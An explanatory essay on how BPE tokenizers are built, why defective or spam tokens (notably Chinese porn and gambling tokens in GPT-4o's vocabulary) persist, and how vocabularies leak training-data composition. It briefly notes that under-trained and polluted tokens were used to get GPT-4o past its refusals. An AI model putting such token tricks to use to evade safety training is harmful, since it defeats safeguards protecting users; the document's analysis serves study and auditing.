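# Tokenizer construction as an early and irreversible safety decision

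## How a tokenizer is built and when it becomes fixed

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into numbers for the model and converts the model's output back into text. The tokenizer contains a fixed list of text pieces, called the vocabulary. Each piece is a token with its own number, and it can be a word, part of a word, a run of spaces or a single byte. In the vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, "the" is token 1169, and the same word with a space in front of it is token 262. The model has to learn during training that these two separate tokens mean the same thing.

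Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, observe that the tokenizer therefore determines how the data will look before the model is trained on any of it. This order matters for safety because vocabularies contain defects. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, examined two dozen models and found that every one had tokens that rarely or never appeared in training, typically 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. Such tokens can produce garbled output and may help a user get past a model's guardrails. They are already in place when developers begin to train the model to refuse harmful requests, which is why building a tokenizer can look like an early and irreversible safety decision.

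### Building the vocabulary

The usual method for building a tokenizer is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a technique for compressing data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, applied it to bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store all text as bytes. In the common UTF-8 standard, an English letter takes one byte, a Korean character takes three, and no character takes more than four. A tokenizer that starts from the 256 possible bytes can represent any text. Starting from whole characters would have required more than 130,000 entries before any longer tokens were added. But text split into bytes makes long sequences, and a model can attend to only a limited number of tokens at once. BPE shortens the text by giving frequent sequences their own tokens.

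The developers first gather a tokenizer corpus, the text from which the procedure takes its counts. This corpus is usually smaller than the data they later train the model on, and it may deliberately differ from that data. For example, Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* that more Japanese text in the tokenizer corpus yields more Japanese tokens, and so shorter sequences when the model handles Japanese. Gathering the corpus is also the developers' first chance to clean the data. *Binary BPE* (2025), which builds tokenizers for executable files, filters out every block with more than 7.0 bits of entropy per byte because such blocks probably hold compressed, encrypted or random data.

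Next, a pattern cuts the corpus into short stretches called pretokens, each roughly a word with its leading space. Merges cannot cross pretoken boundaries (*TokEval*, 2026). Radford and colleagues added a similar rule because plain BPE had used separate vocabulary entries for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". If the pattern splits at spaces, "New York" can never become one token, however common it is (*TokSuite*, 2025). The pattern also affects which junk tokens can form. OpenAI's pattern for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 allows a token to start with a single punctuation mark, and Land and Bartolo trace oddities such as "$PostalCodesNL" to that allowance.

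The procedure then counts every pair of neighboring tokens inside the pretokens, creates a new token t for the most frequent pair, replaces that pair with t throughout the corpus, and counts again. Shao (2026), in *Pruned BPE*, writes the choice as (a, b) = arg max f(x, y), where f(x, y) is the number of times y directly follows x in the current corpus. Each choice appends one merge rule, (a, b) → t, to an ordered list.

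Suppose the corpus, ignoring spaces, contains "the" 10 times, "then" 6 times and the spam string "xqz" 8 times. At the start, every letter is a token. "t" and "h" appear together 16 times, 10 in "the" and 6 in "then", and so do "h" and "e". If ties go to the first pair, the five merges are as follows.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | The three strings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
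| 1 | t + h (tied with h + e) | 16 | th | th·e, th·e·n, x·q·z |
| 2 | th + e | 16 | the | the, the·n, x·q·z |
| 3 | x + q (tied with q + z) | 8 | xq | the, the·n, xq·z |
| 4 | xq + z | 8 | xqz | the, the·n, xqz |
| 5 | the + n | 6 | then | the, then, xqz |

The procedure has no built-in stopping point, so developers choose a vocabulary size and run merges until the list reaches it. In the example, that size is 261 tokens, made up of 256 bytes and five merges. A smaller vocabulary is the beginning of a larger one built from the same corpus, and *Binary BPE* uses this to compare sizes. With only four merges, the example would produce a token for the spam but none for "then", because the spam occurs eight times and "then" only six. The count is the same whether the eight occurrences come from eight web pages or from one. Land and Bartolo found a real case of this in StarCoder2, a family of models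 for code, where a single document illustrating the maximum length of Java variable names produced several long tokens.

Vocabularies in Land and Bartolo's sample range from 32,000 entries for Llama 2 to 256,000 for Gemma. A larger vocabulary makes sequences shorter, but every entry takes memory and computation, and each appears less often in training. Karpathy and Turgutlu treat the size as something to settle by experiment, but developers then have to commit to a vocabulary on rather thin evidence, because the standard score for such experiments is not neutral. That score, bits per byte, is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a test text, and it equals tokens per byte times bits per token. A larger vocabulary lowers tokens per byte and raises bits per token. Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated the score for models that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability,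 so that each token took log₂ V bits in a vocabulary of V tokens. The vocabulary size with the best score was still about 24,000 on English web text, 117,000 on Russian and 504 on Hindi. Among 85 trained models that had read the same documents through different tokenizers, bits per byte accounted for less than a tenth of the variance in results on any of four benchmarks.

Developers add special tokens last, by hand, to mark structure such as the end of a document or the start of a user's message. These tokens are not involved in the merging. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens consist of 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens made by merging, and a single special token that marks the end of a document.

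### What the merges leave behind

After the fifth merge, the corpus contains only "the", "then" and "xqz". The tokens "th" and "xq" no longer occur in it. Each was the most frequent pair when BPE created it and was later merged into a longer token, but both stay in the vocabulary because BPE never removes a token. Such leftover tokens are called merge residue. Shao measures it by "final exposure", the number of times a token occurs in the corpus after all the merges. In this example, final exposure is 10 for "the", 8 for "xqz", 6 for "then", and 0 for "th" and "xq". Shao's real examples include "vironment", left over from building "environment", and "ournal", left over from building "journal". In Chinese or Korean, the residue can be a few of a character's bytes, which are not readable text.

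In the example, the zero for "xq" is more serious than the zero for "th". A new text containing "this" will use "th" again, since no rule joins "th" to "i", but no ordinary English word will use "xq".

The token "xqz" poses a different problem. Its final exposure in the tokenizer corpus is higher than that of "then", so a check for residue would not flag it. If the developers build the tokenizer from unfiltered text but then filter spam out of the model's training data, the string disappears from that data while its token remains in the vocabulary. Any user can still type the string, but the model has never been trained on it. Such tokens are called under-trained. To prevent them, Land and Bartolo first recommend processing the tokenizer corpus, the training data and the text in deployment identically, and making the tokenizer corpus representative of the training data.

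### One text, many possible splits

Pair counting ends permanently when the merge list is complete. To tokenize a new text, the program splits it into bytes and repeatedly merges whichever neighboring pair comes earliest in the list, regardless of how often that pair occurs in the new text. *LLBPE* (2026) describes this division between a training phase and an encoding phase. With the five rules above, "then" becomes th·e·n, the·n, and finally the single token "then". The same text always produces the same result, called its canonical tokenization.

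The vocabulary would allow other ways to spell the word:

- then
- the + n
- th + e + n
- t + h + e + n

All four decode to the same text, but the tokenizer only ever produces the first. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-2's token numbers for the shorter word "the". The canonical form is 1169, but 83, 258 ("t" and "he") and 400, 68 ("th" and "e") also spell it. The canonical split isn't always the one a person would pick. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary.

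A text has one canonical tokenization, but the number of other possible tokenizations grows exponentially with its length. "Hello, world" already has hundreds. Developers normally pass all their training text through the tokenizer, so the model is not trained on noncanonical splits. (Exceptions include BPE-dropout, which skips merges at random to expose the model to several splits.) The model can still process these splits if someone supplies the token numbers directly, and it assigns each of them a small but nonzero probability in its own output. It is easy to check whether a split is canonical by turning its token numbers back into text, tokenizing that text again, and comparing the results.

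### Why each token has its own row

If the bytes take the numbers 0 to 255 and the merges follow in order, "xqz" is token 259. The model receives only this number and uses it to look up a row in the input embedding matrix, a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row is the token's embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts and the first layer works with. In the smallest GPT-2 the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, about 38.6 million in all.

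Nothing about spelling goes into the row, so the fact that "xqz" contains "xq" has no effect on how rows 258 and 259 relate. Only the token number links a row to a piece of text. If someone swapped the numbers of "then" and "xqz" in the vocabulary and left the matrix alone, the model would process each as if it were the other.

A second matrix, at the model's output, converts vectors back into scores for tokens. The model multiplies the last layer's vector h by the matrix's row uᵢ for each token i to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ for the next token. Training reduces −log p for the token that actually came next. The derivative of this loss with respect to uᵢ is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Every output row therefore changes at every step, even if its token never occurs in the training data. The yᵢ of such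 a token is always 0, so each step pushes its row away from h and makes the token less likely.

An input row, by contrast, receives a training signal only when its token appears in the text. Land and Bartolo explain that the input row of a token that never appears stays at its random starting values or, if the developers apply weight decay (a routine that shrinks weights a little at each step), drifts toward zero. Training therefore teaches the model very reliably not to write "xqz" without teaching it how to read it.

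That account assumes two separate matrices, but some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use one matrix for both input and output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 and Gemma tie their embeddings, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 do not, and the Qwen3 family does so in models of up to 4 billion parameters but not in those of 8 billion or more. Tying saves the largest share of parameters in small models. In the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia, which does not tie, the two matrices hold more than 73 percent of all parameters. In a tied model, the embedding of "xqz" is trained only for output, yet the model must also use it as input. This is an extreme case of a general bias towards output in tied embeddings. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B and found the tied matrix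 closer to the untied output matrix than to the untied input matrix (average cosine similarity 0.72 against 0.53, after a linear alignment).

### From the first merge to deployment

Mistakes in the vocabulary are easy to fix until a model has trained on it. A developer who notices a mistaken token such as "xqz" can clean the corpus and run BPE again. Land and Bartolo recommend looking for such tokens after small test runs, before the main training begins.

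Pretraining comes next. The model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens, and its weights adapt to this way of splitting text from the first step. Karpathy and Turgutlu note that developers typically convert the entire training text into token numbers beforehand and can then discard the original. The vocabulary may stay in use for a very long time. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes a Liquid AI model that had trained on 12 trillion tokens at its release and then on more, up to 35 trillion, all with the same vocabulary of about 65,000 entries.

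Post-training follows, often after a middle stage with longer and better texts. Here developers turn a predictor of text into an assistant, and here most safety training takes place: the model learns from example conversations and from feedback to follow instructions and to decline some of them. Developers often add special tokens for the turns of a conversation at this stage. Karpathy and Turgutlu call this "model surgery", since each new token needs a new row in the input matrix and another in the output layer. Deployment is the last step. By then a good deal rests on the vocabulary:

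- The weights. This means the embedding matrices row by row, and also all the layers between them, which have learned to work with exactly these rows.
- The chat format. The markers that separate the developer's instructions, the user's words and the model's reply are entries in the vocabulary.
- Filters that remove or block particular tokens, or that stop a user from typing a marker and having the software treat it as a real one.
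- Tools, where the model signals a call to a search engine or another program with tokens reserved for the purpose.
- Other models, if developers want to train a smaller one on this model's outputs or exchange parts between the two.

Some items on this list are harder to change than others. A filter is ordinary software that an engineer can rewrite in an afternoon. The middle layers of the network are the hardest part to adapt, even though they contain no token numbers, because what they have learned depends on the old rows.

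### Three meanings of "irreversible"

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem et al., 2026) states that "vocabulary artifacts become fixed and propagate throughout training and deployment". These artifacts include fragments of HTML, pieces of web addresses and stray control characters. It is a position paper without new experiments, and it does not treat the situation as hopeless. It recommends auditing existing models and discusses how to adapt old tokenizers. The quoted claim rests on the order of the stages, which shows that a defect will be present at every later stage unless somebody acts. Calling a defect "irreversible" implies at least that acting would fail, which the order of the stages cannot show. The word can also mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence.

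Tokenizer construction would be irreversible in one sense if developers could not repair a defect in a finished model. For "xqz", however, they could try training its row afterwards on sentences that contain the string, or keeping the string from reaching the model. Experiments would need to show how well these remedies work and whether they restore the safety behavior that the defect disturbed.

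A second sense, that developers cannot replace the tokenizer of a finished model, is doubtful if taken literally. Smith and colleagues enlarged the vocabulary of the Liquid AI model from about 65,000 to 128,000 entries and recovered its earlier quality. This took a trillion tokens of training, 600 billion for the new embedding rows alone and 400 billion for the whole model, compared with the 35 trillion the model had already been trained on. However, they extended the old vocabulary and kept its merges. Of the 64,400 entries in active use, 63,151 kept their embedding rows and were only renumbered, and a token like "xqz" would have been carried over with them. Developers can also remove tokens. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) reports a method for pruning redundant tokens from a trained model without loss of performance. Switching to an unrelated vocabulary is harder than extending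 or pruning the old one, since the new tokens may not break down neatly into old ones.

Developers can technically build a new tokenizer for the next model, so the choice is not irreversible in the third sense. A new model has no weights to protect, and running BPE again takes little compute compared with pretraining. Developers might still keep the old tokenizer for convenience or compatibility. Alqahtani and colleagues observe that many projects reuse an existing tokenizer by default. They consider this reasonable where a developer wants to train on an older model's outputs or keep deployed systems working together, but they ask developers to check the fit first. Without that check, a token like "xqz" can be carried over into later models.

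## Spam and pornography in the vocabulary, and what they reveal about training data

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o with o200k, a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. It encodes non-English text in fewer tokens than OpenAI's previous vocabulary did, which makes prompts in those languages cheaper to process. The next day, Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in the published vocabulary. MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024) reports that only three of them were common in everyday conversation, and that the other 97 came from pornography and gambling. The longest, at ten and a half characters, translates as "free Japanese porn video to watch".

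The longest Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were ordinary terms such as "life cycles", Zhengyang Geng of Carnegie Mellon University told MIT Technology Review. Deedy Das, an investor who once worked on Google Search, found that the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens in o200k were words from the news, such as "Narendra" and "Pakistan". He guessed that few spammers write in those languages. One user on X, however, reported Korean tokens similar to the Chinese spam. Cai suspected that OpenAI had not properly cleaned the Chinese part of its tokenizer corpus. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions, so outsiders don't know which filters it ran.

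### How a spam phrase becomes a token

Spammers insert their phrases into content farms, and sometimes into legitimate websites, so that search engines will index the phrases without recognizing them as spam. In one example from MIT Technology Review, Google had indexed a search page on a US National Institutes of Health website that listed a Chinese porn site. The porn site's name appears in at least five o200k tokens. A crawler collecting training data downloads the spam along with the rest of a hijacked page.

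*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of the case, describes a hijacked page in mC4, a public multilingual web corpus. Most of the page is ordinary Chinese news, but the name of a lottery game appears 67 times, at the top and bottom. Because BPE counts occurrences and not pages, a thousand pages like this one would give the name a higher count than an everyday phrase that appears once on each of 60,000 pages. A filter that judges pages as a whole may let such a page through, because most of it is news.

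The Chinese writing system makes long spam tokens possible. In English every space starts a new pretoken, so "free video to watch" can never become one token. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a whole phrase can sit inside a single pretoken. Everyday Chinese phrases could also merge into long tokens, but people vary their wording, while spammers paste the same string repeatedly. Spam is therefore overrepresented among the longest tokens, and Cai's figure of 97 out of 100 does not apply to the vocabulary as a whole.

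### How much of the vocabulary is polluted

Zhang and colleagues went through the Chinese tokens of two or more characters in o200k. Six researchers with doctorates in fields from philosophy to computer science first agreed on a definition. A polluted token is one that encodes "undesirable, uncommon, or useless content" by the standards of mainstream Chinese. The panel distinguished five types:

- Adult content, including euphemisms. "Green grass", for example, is the name of a well-known pornographic app.
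- Online gambling, such as "everyday lottery".
- Online games, mainly unofficial servers, such as "Legend private server".
- Online video, such as "watch online".
- Anomalous phrases, such as "leave something for the master".

The panel and six students then labeled 3,920 tokens and judged 912 of them, or 23 percent, to be polluted, including 522 for gambling and 277 for adult content. Judging by the counts, the 23 percent covers all five types of pollution and includes two-character tokens, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of porn and gambling among tokens of more than two characters. Among those longer tokens, the polluted share is 46.6 percent.

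Some other vocabularies have 28,000 Chinese tokens or more, too many for the panel to label by hand. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GLM-4-32B, a Chinese language model, on the panel's labels. This detector also receives the top ten Google results for each token, because the characters alone often don't reveal what it means. For instance, the characters for "wool" and "film" together mean a pornographic film. The detector's results add eight vocabularies to the census, which now covers nine, used by 23 models. The census counts only tokens of more than two characters.

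| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models (o200k) | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | 6 | 5.77% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

The gap between o200k and the rest is probably wider still, because the detector applied the label too broadly. In Qwen's vocabulary it flagged "sports lottery", the video platform iQiYi and the popular game *Honor of Kings*. In DeepSeek's it flagged "sexual disease" and a fragment of the name Aristotle, and in GLM-4's a recipe phrase about heating vegetable oil. These are odd tokens, but they are not the kind Cai found. The 5.77 percent for Llama 3 and MiniCPM looks high only because each has so few long Chinese tokens,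 about a hundred.

OpenAI's models handle their own polluted tokens badly. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain and repeat Chinese tokens, it correctly explained 88.0 percent of normal tokens but only 43.7 percent of polluted ones, and it repeated 96.0 percent of normal tokens but only 54.2 percent of polluted ones. GPT-4.1, which has the same vocabulary, did about as badly. GPT-4 Turbo, which has the older vocabulary and splits the same phrases into smaller pieces, repeated all the polluted phrases. Its explanation score was still 14 percentage points lower for polluted phrases than for normal ones, so some of GPT-4o's 44-point drop probably comes from the obscurity of the phrases. The rest of the drop, and all of the trouble with repeating, seems to come from the tokens themselves.

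Geng also told the magazine that he had used such tokens to get GPT-4o past its refusals. Two public registers of AI failures classify the problem differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 729* lists the original discovery as an incident, caused unintentionally by humans before deployment. The OECD's *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds* (2025) classifies the problem as a hazard because the coverage reported no direct harm.

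### From a token's number to a share of web pages

BPE numbers tokens in the order in which it creates them, and it creates the most frequent ones first. A token's number is therefore a rough clue to how often the string occurred in the tokenizer corpus. Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers on open corpora, where they could count every token, and fitted a curve of the form

F(i) = eᵃ · iᵇ

where F(i) is the frequency of token number i, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. The real points scatter around it, so they fitted three lines: one near the bottom of the cloud, one through the median and one near the top. The method gives a range for each token and, from the median line, a single best estimate.

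The researchers first tested the method on data they could inspect. They estimated that 3.13 percent of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14 percent. The estimate was the right order of magnitude but about 46 percent too high. Accuracy also varied between corpora. When they predicted token frequencies in Dolma, another open corpus, from curves fitted to three others, only 60 to 69 percent fell within the predicted range. For the other corpora, at least 96 percent did.

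They then applied the method to one token in o200k, number 185,946, which is the Chinese name of a Japanese adult-film actress. The calculation has three steps:

1. The median curve turns the token's number into an estimated 0.000085 percent of the Chinese text.
2. Pages in Common Crawl (a large public archive of the web) that contain the name show how much of such a page the name takes up. The published figures imply about 0.017 percent.
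3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.5 percent, the share of the Chinese data that consists of pages like these.

As a check, they mixed pages containing the name into the Pile, an open corpus, at a rate of 0.5 percent, and trained a tokenizer on the result. The name became token 181,497, close to its number in o200k. Three fragments that BPE creates while building the name also got numbers close to theirs in o200k. Other mixing rates gave clearly different numbers.

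The agreement is impressive, but the estimate depends on several assumptions. It assumes that the curve from the open corpora holds for OpenAI's corpus, and the Dolma result shows that it may not. It also assumes that the pages in OpenAI's corpus mention the name about as densely as those in Common Crawl, and that the name and its fragments come from nowhere else. In addition, the estimate gives 0.5 percent as a share of the Chinese data, but in the check the pages made up 0.5 percent of a mixture with the Pile, which is largely English. The check therefore supports a share of the whole corpus, which would be much more spam. Finally, a vocabulary is evidence only about the tokenizer corpus. Zhang and colleagues write about GPT-4o's training data, which assumes that the two are the same. They acknowledge that they cannot verify the result without OpenAI's data.

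The same paper also claims that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as the polite Chinese word for "hello", and a Chinese headline in the OECD register repeats this. The figure seems to come from a misreading of the formula, which weights each token by its length in bytes. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, so length alone gives a factor of 2.5. The tokens are at similar positions in the vocabulary, 185,946 and 188,633, so by the paper's own curve they occurred almost equally often. Near-equal frequency is still embarrassing for a Chinese corpus, but it is a much smaller anomaly than the one claimed.

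### Whether the model itself learned from the spam

There are two accounts of what happened to the spam after OpenAI built o200k. In the first, OpenAI removed it before training the model, so the spam tokens stayed in the vocabulary but appeared in little or no training text. Sander Land, who co-wrote *Fishing for Magikarp*, told MIT Technology Review that this is sometimes hard to avoid, because developers build the tokenizer early and keep filtering the training data for months. In the second account, much of the spam stayed in the training data. The difference matters for safety because the model would be unable to read the spam tokens in the first case but would have learned from the spam in the second.

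The poor results on explaining and repeating tokens fit the first account, but Zhang and colleagues favor a version of the second, in which the spam was present in pretraining and absent from the later stages. They observed that GPT models given one polluted token tend to respond with related ones, and that such phrases appear in long runs on hijacked pages. Their argument is reasonable because training lowers the output score of any token that never occurs, so a model trained without these tokens should hardly ever produce them.

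Attempts to extract memorized text from OpenAI's models had not turned up much Chinese spam, which also lends some support to the first account. However, the best-known extraction work dates from November 2023, half a year before GPT-4o, so it tested models with the older, clean vocabulary.

Better evidence became available in August 2025, when OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, which use the o200k tokens. Anyone can now measure the length of each token's embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is one way to look for under-trained tokens. About 936 embeddings have a length of only around 2. They belong to reserved tokens, to single bytes that rarely or never appear in text, and to one strange byte sequence. The spam tokens are not in this group, and several have some of the longest embeddings of all tokens outside the basic English character set,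 along with names of Indian cities and Thai phrases about football. If the model had never seen the spam tokens, weight decay would probably have shrunk their embeddings like those of the reserved tokens.

This reasoning is uncertain because many things besides a token's frequency affect the length of its embedding. It also assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay to the embeddings and that the model does not share one matrix between input and output. The second assumption appears to hold, since gpt-oss has a separate output matrix. The 936 short embeddings partly address the doubt about weight decay. Whether decay or small starting values left them short, something happened to the spam tokens that did not happen to those 936 tokens. But this doesn't explain why the spam embeddings are longer than those of ordinary words, and only an experiment that varies the training data could settle what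 the length means.

Prompting the models is a more direct test. A model receives only a token's number, so if it can translate the token, the token must have appeared in its training data. GPT-5 partly translated token 162,657, a phrase about watching explicit videos for free. It identified the text as Chinese and as something about watching, but understated the sexual meaning. A wider test used the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. It prompted gpt-oss and GPT-5 models four times per token for an English translation and the language. Anthropic's Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases are intelligible. OpenAI's models reliably recognized a few of the spam tokens and never recognized many others.

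The tokens the models recognized also tended to have more search hits on GitHub, the site where programmers share code (Spearman's rank correlation 0.448). GitHub hosts some spam repositories, but also blocklists of phrases for content moderation, so a model could have learned a pornographic phrase from one of these lists without training on any pornography. The correlation does not prove that GitHub was the source, because a phrase with many hits there may be common everywhere. The test also cannot show what share of all the spam tokens the models recognize, because its 50 tokens were chosen for their long embeddings.

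The output side of gpt-oss looks quite different. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, examined the output matrices of three models by singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix W into a set of directions ordered by their strength. With W = USVᵀ, each token v receives the score

WPS(v) = Σₖ Sₖ · |Uᵥₖ|

where Sₖ is the strength of direction k and Uᵥₖ says how far the token lies along it. In gpt-oss-120b the average score is 9.95. Reserved tokens at the end of the vocabulary score about 0.63, and a dense group of Chinese gambling and lottery phrases scores about 0.87, almost as low. By this measure the model has hardly learned to write them, which suggests that they were rare or absent in training. The score deserves the same caution as the embedding lengths, however. It adds up the sizes of a row's coordinates, so it is itself a measure of length.

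Miyashita reports the opposite pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Chinese model. Some of the strongest directions in its output matrix correspond to vocabulary that Miyashita withholds as unfit for publication, and infers was over-represented in pretraining. The same clusters appear in the base and post-trained models, so alignment training did not remove them. If this inference is right, unwanted text can mostly disappear from one model's data before training but remain abundant in another's.

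The Qwen result is weak evidence on its own, though, because readers cannot see the list and a strong direction does not necessarily reflect frequent text. In Gemma-2-2B, the same method ranks eighteenth-century spellings such as "itfelf" and "Monfieur" at the top. Miyashita takes this as a sign that Google trained on many old books. But these spellings are almost certainly not among the most common strings in Gemma's data, and a strong direction might equally group tokens that the model rarely saw.

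For o200k, the evidence best fits partial removal. The models learned some spam tokens and not others, and the gambling phrases look almost unused in gpt-oss's output matrix. OpenAI probably filtered out most of the spam after building the tokenizer, while some reached the models through GitHub or other pages that passed the filters. These measurements can't show how much spam remained.

### Reading the mixture from the merge list

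A published vocabulary reveals more about its training data than the presence of spam. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed how to work out the proportions of languages and other kinds of text in a tokenizer's corpus. This is possible because each merge joins the pair that was most frequent at that step. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the corpus contained a lot of computer code.

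Suppose a corpus consists of English, with share α, and code, with share 1 − α. In samples of equal size, pair A occurs 10 times in English and 2 times in code, pair B 4 and 8 times, and pair C 9 times and once. If the tokenizer merged A first, A must have been at least as frequent as B:

10α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 4α + 8(1 − α), so α ≥ 1/2.

If it merged B next, ahead of C, and the first merge did not affect their counts, then

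4α + 8(1 − α) ≥ 9α + (1 − α), so α ≤ 7/12.

Two merges are enough to place the share of English between 50 and 58 percent. A real merge list gives a vast number of such inequalities. No set of proportions satisfies all of them, because the investigator's samples differ from the original corpus, so Hayase and colleagues look for the proportions that violate them least.

In trials on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of 112 languages, the typical error was around a hundredth of a percentage point. For mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was a little over one percentage point. The method estimated that the training data for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99 percent English and that the data for GPT-3.5's was 63 percent code. It estimated that the data for o200k was 39 percent non-English, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1 percent. OpenAI had not disclosed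 any of these proportions in such detail.

### Testing for a single website

The owner of a website can't learn from proportions whether a developer used that site. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) were the first to test for this, in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*. They took 4,133 websites from C4, a public web corpus, trained tokenizers on a random half of them, and tried to identify those sites from the finished vocabulary. Their best method uses "shadow" tokenizers, which the investigator trains with and without a given site. If the target vocabulary shares more of its unusual tokens with the shadow tokenizers trained on the site, the site was probably in the corpus. A shadow tokenizer takes about a minute and a half to train, whereas a comparable test on a language model would require pretraining one from scratch.

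The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. With 96 shadow tokenizers, Tong and colleagues reached 0.693 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.771 for one of 200,000, the size of o200k. A larger vocabulary includes rarer strings, so it reveals more about the training data. Large sites are also easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.882 for sites of 800 to 1,200 pages at the largest vocabulary size.

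Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain where the signal comes from and use it better. In their simplified model, a string becomes a token if it occurs at least θ times in the corpus. Say θ is 100. A string that occurs 5,000 times elsewhere becomes a token whether or not the site is included, so its presence is no evidence. A string that occurs 95 times elsewhere and 20 times on the site becomes a token only with the site's help. More generally, if B is the string's unknown count elsewhere and f its count on the site, the evidence from finding it in the vocabulary is

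log [ P(B ≥ θ − f) / P(B ≥ θ) ]

which is largest for strings that are rare elsewhere and frequent on the site. The order of the merges, so informative about languages, should add almost nothing here, because a single site is too small to change it much. Tests based on merge order did indeed perform at about chance level in the experiments of Tong and colleagues.

The improved test splits the site's text with the target tokenizer and measures what share of the tokens is rare, meaning that few shadow vocabularies contain them. It then subtracts the average share under shadows trained without the site, since some sites use more unusual words. On the same benchmark, with 20 shadow tokenizers, Jain and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.693 to 0.750 at 80,000 tokens and from 0.771 to 0.875 at 200,000. The gain is smaller when false positives are held to 1 percent. The new test then finds 36.8 percent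 of the members at the largest size, against 34.6 percent for the old one, and does slightly worse than the old one at the three smaller sizes.

Developers can try to hide the signal. Jain and colleagues examined several defences against an investigator who knows which one is in use and adapts the test to it.

| Defence | AUC of the best adapted test |
|---|---|
| Remove the tokens most distinctive of particular sites | 0.694 |
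| Remove tokens with fewer than 64 occurrences | 0.761 |
| Remove tokens with fewer than 256 occurrences | about 0.591 |
| Choose merges partly at random | 0.710–0.712 |
| Limit how much each site can contribute | 0.725 |

Removing distinctive tokens lowers the original test's AUC to 0.548, but a member site's text then breaks into unusually many small pieces, which an adapted test can detect. Limiting each site's contribution lowered the AUC to 0.523 with a vocabulary of 12,000, but the protection faded at 200,000. The only defence that came near to hiding the sites deleted about 115,000 tokens, more than half the vocabulary. Milder pruning doesn't stop the leak, though it reduces compression only slightly. In the experiments of Tong and colleagues, removing tokens with fewer than 64 occurrences from a 200,000-token vocabulary lowered compression of English text from 5.025 to 5.000 bytes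 per token.

### Auditing or leaking

The case for keeping vocabularies public is strong. Cai took one day to find a defect that OpenAI had missed or ignored, which he could do only because the company had published its vocabulary. Customers who pay by the token can check their bills against a public tokenizer. Outsiders can see which languages a developer neglected, and site owners get a test that doesn't need the developer's cooperation. Developers who release a model's weights have to release its tokenizer anyway, because nobody could use the model without it.

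A vocabulary mainly leaks the developer's own secrets about which data it collected. Individuals are at less risk because the tests work on whole websites, and best on large ones, but they are not entirely safe. Tong and colleagues trace the token "davidjl" in OpenAI's vocabularies to a Reddit user's data. A person whose name becomes a token cannot have it removed from copies that are already public. This is a reason to remove names and other uncommon strings from a vocabulary before release, but not a good reason to keep the vocabulary secret.

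The tests are weaker evidence against a developer than their AUC suggests. At 200,000 tokens, the test of Jain and colleagues catches 36.8 percent of members and wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members. If half of the tested sites were members, 97 percent of the flagged sites would be members. If only one in a hundred were, that figure would drop to 27 percent, and most accusations would be false. The investigator also needs sample data similar to the developer's and must know how the developer trained the tokenizer. The benchmark met both conditions by design.

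Even a correct result shows only that the text was in the tokenizer corpus. A developer may filter text out after building the vocabulary, as o200k illustrates, so an auditor also has to query the model to show that it learned from the text.

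## Under-trained tokens: how they arise and how they are found

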